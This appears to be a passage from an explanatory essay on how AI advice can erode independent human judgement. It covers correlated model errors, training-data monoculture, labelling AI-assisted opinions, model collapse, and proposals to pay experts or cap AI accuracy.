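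Sasahara and colleagues suggest that future experiments compare three ways to present a panel. A system could show every verdict, show the verdicts with the margin and an estimate of confidence, or give one combined answer and let users open the full panel. They also advise keeping a minority answer visible if it warns of a serious danger.

### Models that fail together

These calculations assume that the advisers err independently. Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a user asks the second to check the first. The value of the check depends heavily on their error correlation:

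| Error correlation | How often the models agree | Chance that an agreed answer is right | Share of the first model's mistakes that the second contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 94.0% | 45% |
| 0.77 | 96% | 91.7% | 21% |

In Spiro's forecasting test, the correlation between leading models was 0.77, or roughly 0.5 after allowing for luck. At those levels, a second model used as a check would miss more than half of the first one's mistakes. The user would also see fewer disagreements and might be wrongly reassured.

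Sasahara and colleagues propose using this lack of disagreement as a test. If a panel's members disagree less often than independent advisers would, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal ability, they probably share errors. But analysts have to estimate how hard the questions are, which raises the difficulty Jo and colleagues described.

Variety also matters if the models discuss a question before they answer. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimate the number of disks in a jar and then try to agree in a simulated chat room. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the squared error of their agreed estimates was about 16 percent lower than that of their averaged first estimates. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. But when a discussion ends in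 consensus, the user gets one answer and never sees the dissent that helped people in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment.

### What no number of models can fix

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes if they learned from data with the same gap. Suppose one in a thousand job applicants belongs to a group with unusual but good qualifications, and an industry database covers 1,000 past applicants. There is a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the database includes nobody from the group. In that case, every model trained on it may reject every qualified member of the group. The database would need about 4,600 people to reduce this chance to 1 percent, and about 6,900 to reduce it to 0.1 percent.

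*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. If the chance that all the models fail on the same person must be at most γ, the amount of data needed grows, in the worst case, in proportion to log(1/γ). Training more models on the same data can't make up for having too little of it.

Shared errors can come from chance as well as from missing data. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting point, and an unlucky choice can cause a mistake that the data did not make inevitable. In that case, training more models on the same data with new random choices makes it less likely that every model fails on the same person. Another option is to split the data and train each model on a different part. Each model then learns from less data, but Cohen and colleagues conclude that using two such models will often make a shared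 failure less likely than using one model twice.

Their results concern simple yes-or-no classifiers and the chance that every model is wrong. That measure suits a job applicant who needs only one offer, but it is not enough for a user who follows the majority, because a majority can be wrong even when some models are right.

### Answers that vary or show both sides

A developer could also make one model give different users different answers, but the group would gain only if those answers drew on different evidence. Random variation would make each user's answer less reliable without correcting the group's errors. Suppose a chatbot's evidence favours the better of two solar firms 70 percent of the time. If the chatbot recommends the favoured firm to a random 70 percent of users and the other firm to the rest, each user's chance of getting the right answer falls from 70 to 58 percent. Most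 users are still recommended the favoured firm, so the majority of a large group is still wrong whenever the evidence favours the worse firm.

The chatbot could say how strong its evidence is. An owner who hears only "choose A" may dismiss a cousin's bad experience with firm A. If the chatbot says its evidence favours A by seven to three, and the cousin's story is equally strong evidence against A, the owner can see that the two cancel out. The user loses no accuracy this way, but it works only if the chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

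Showing the best argument for each firm might have the same effect as a single dissenting AI, making people feel free to use what they know. It could also confuse them, as the three-to-two votes did, or make a settled question look open. Sasahara and colleagues distinguish between questions with a true answer, such as whether two drugs interact, and questions of value, such as whether a policy is fair. They favour combining answers to questions with a true answer, but warn that giving a single answer to a question of value can hide legitimate disagreement from millions of users.

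### Labelling AI-assisted judgements

After people have taken advice, labels could show others which judgements used AI. Suppose six owners have chosen firm A and four have chosen B. If all ten choices are treated as independent signals, each right 70% of the time, they favour A by 5.4 to one. But if labels show that all six who chose A followed the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time, while the other four judged alone, there is only one signal for A against four for B. The evidence then favours B by almost 13 to one.

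A label that says only "used AI" would not show how far each person relied on the AI. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment, people who asked the chatbot accepted about 80 percent of its wrong answers, so their answers added little to the chatbot's own. But in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who saw AI advice mostly stuck to their first answer. An observer who counted their answers as one judgement would ignore much of what they knew. The observer would learn more from a record of what each person thought before asking, which is another reason to keep one.

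The evidence on whether people would use such labels is indirect and not very encouraging. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, most people failed to correct for overlapping information even when told exactly how it overlapped, but drawing their attention to the original signals helped a lot. A review site could therefore adjust for the overlap on its readers' behalf, for example by showing the average of AI-assisted reviews separately from the rest. The small language models that Huang and colleagues trained could largely ignore repeated evidence, provided the prompt stated where each report came from.

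Labels showing whether someone used AI to form a judgement depend on honesty and memory. A person who asked a chatbot months ago may not remember which of their opinions came from it, and a seller who posts favourable reviews has a reason to leave the label off. Labels would also miss indirect influence, because someone who copies a neighbour who used a chatbot could truthfully say that they didn't use AI themselves.

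### Slower updates and fresh evidence

People have little reason to take these precautions for the benefit of strangers. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, describe this as a social dilemma. In their theory, each person benefits from using AI, but AI-generated content degrades the data that later models learn from, so without intervention, sensible individual choices can leave everyone worse off. The damage depends on how severe model collapse is and how strong people's incentive is to work without AI.

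Developers could help all users at once by retraining models more slowly or building local ones. In their averaging theory, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that both changes can protect evidence that a fast, global model would obscure. But a slowly retrained model misses recent changes, and a local model learns from fewer sources. Neither approach restores independence if the people who supply the data have already adopted the same advice.

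Another option is to control what enters the shared record. In simulations in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026), raising the accuracy required of new material from 0.5 to 0.8 stopped the decline of both human expertise and the quality of the archive. Someone still has to judge which material is accurate, and that is hardest where few people have independent evidence. An accuracy test would also pass a hundred accurate posts that all repeat one chatbot answer, and a later model could count them as a hundred separate observations.

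Paying people to gather and check evidence addresses the shortage more directly. Robbins proposes permanent jobs for experienced doctors, lawyers, engineers and teachers, who would examine a model's answers in their field. Their corrections would go into professional standards, documentation and the training of later models. This would cost money and take experts away from other work. It would also fail if the experts consulted the model before forming their own views, so employers would need to have them judge first.

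Kallel and El Louadi likewise favour better pooling of knowledge that people have checked. In the theory of knowledge collapse, better pooling always raises welfare and lets society tolerate more accurate AI without a collapse. But the protection grows slowly, because once the pool is large, each doubling of its size adds only the same fixed amount to the AI precision at which knowledge collapses.

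### A limit on accuracy

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar use the same theory to consider a more drastic proposal, in which a regulator deliberately adds random noise to AI recommendations so that people have more reason to investigate for themselves. In the bridge example, the AI's typical error was 4. If the regulator adds noise that is unrelated to that error and has a typical size of 3, users receive advice with a typical error of 5.

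Adding different random noise to each user's AI advice would not by itself make the crowd's errors independent, because the noise largely cancels out in the group's average while the AI's original error still reaches everyone. The best weight for one person to put on the advice falls only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.80. The policy therefore works only if the worse advice leads people to gather more evidence.

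The proposal has two phases. If public knowledge has fallen too low, the regulator first bans AI recommendations until knowledge has recovered enough to sustain itself. The regulator then allows them again but permanently limits their accuracy. In its summary of the research, the MIT Stone Center describes both phases as necessary in general. But according to the paper, the temporary ban is unnecessary if enough public knowledge remains, and the limit has no effect if AI's accuracy is still below the best level.

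The best argument for acting early is that a collapse might be irreversible. In the theory, if people's effort responds strongly enough to incentives, there is a level of public knowledge below which the decline continues even without AI. A ban on AI after that point would not stop the decline.

The main objection to limiting AI's accuracy is that it would give up benefits people already have to prevent a collapse that nobody has observed. Kallel and El Louadi cite studies in which customer-support staff solved problems faster with AI and other professionals wrote faster and better. The risk of collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured, and on how much new knowledge AI itself contributes. If AI contributes enough, the limit could reduce public knowledge as well as private benefits.

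The theory also makes a temporary ban look less harmful than it would be. In the theory, a policy's value is its average welfare over an endless future, so the losses during a ban of any finite length count for nothing. In practice, a ten-year ban on accurate medical advice could harm many patients, and later generations' gains would not compensate them.

Enforcement would be difficult too. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no company wants to make its product worse, and that a country leading in AI has little interest in limiting it. Regulators would also have to define accuracy across thousands of different tasks and check compliance abroad. The researchers see more promise in rules for particular professions and in warnings like those on medicines.

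The possibility of irreversible harm is a good reason to start measuring how much less effort people make when AI advice improves, but a much weaker reason to make that advice worse now. Paying for fresh evidence and sharing it more widely would also protect public knowledge, and nobody would lose accurate advice.
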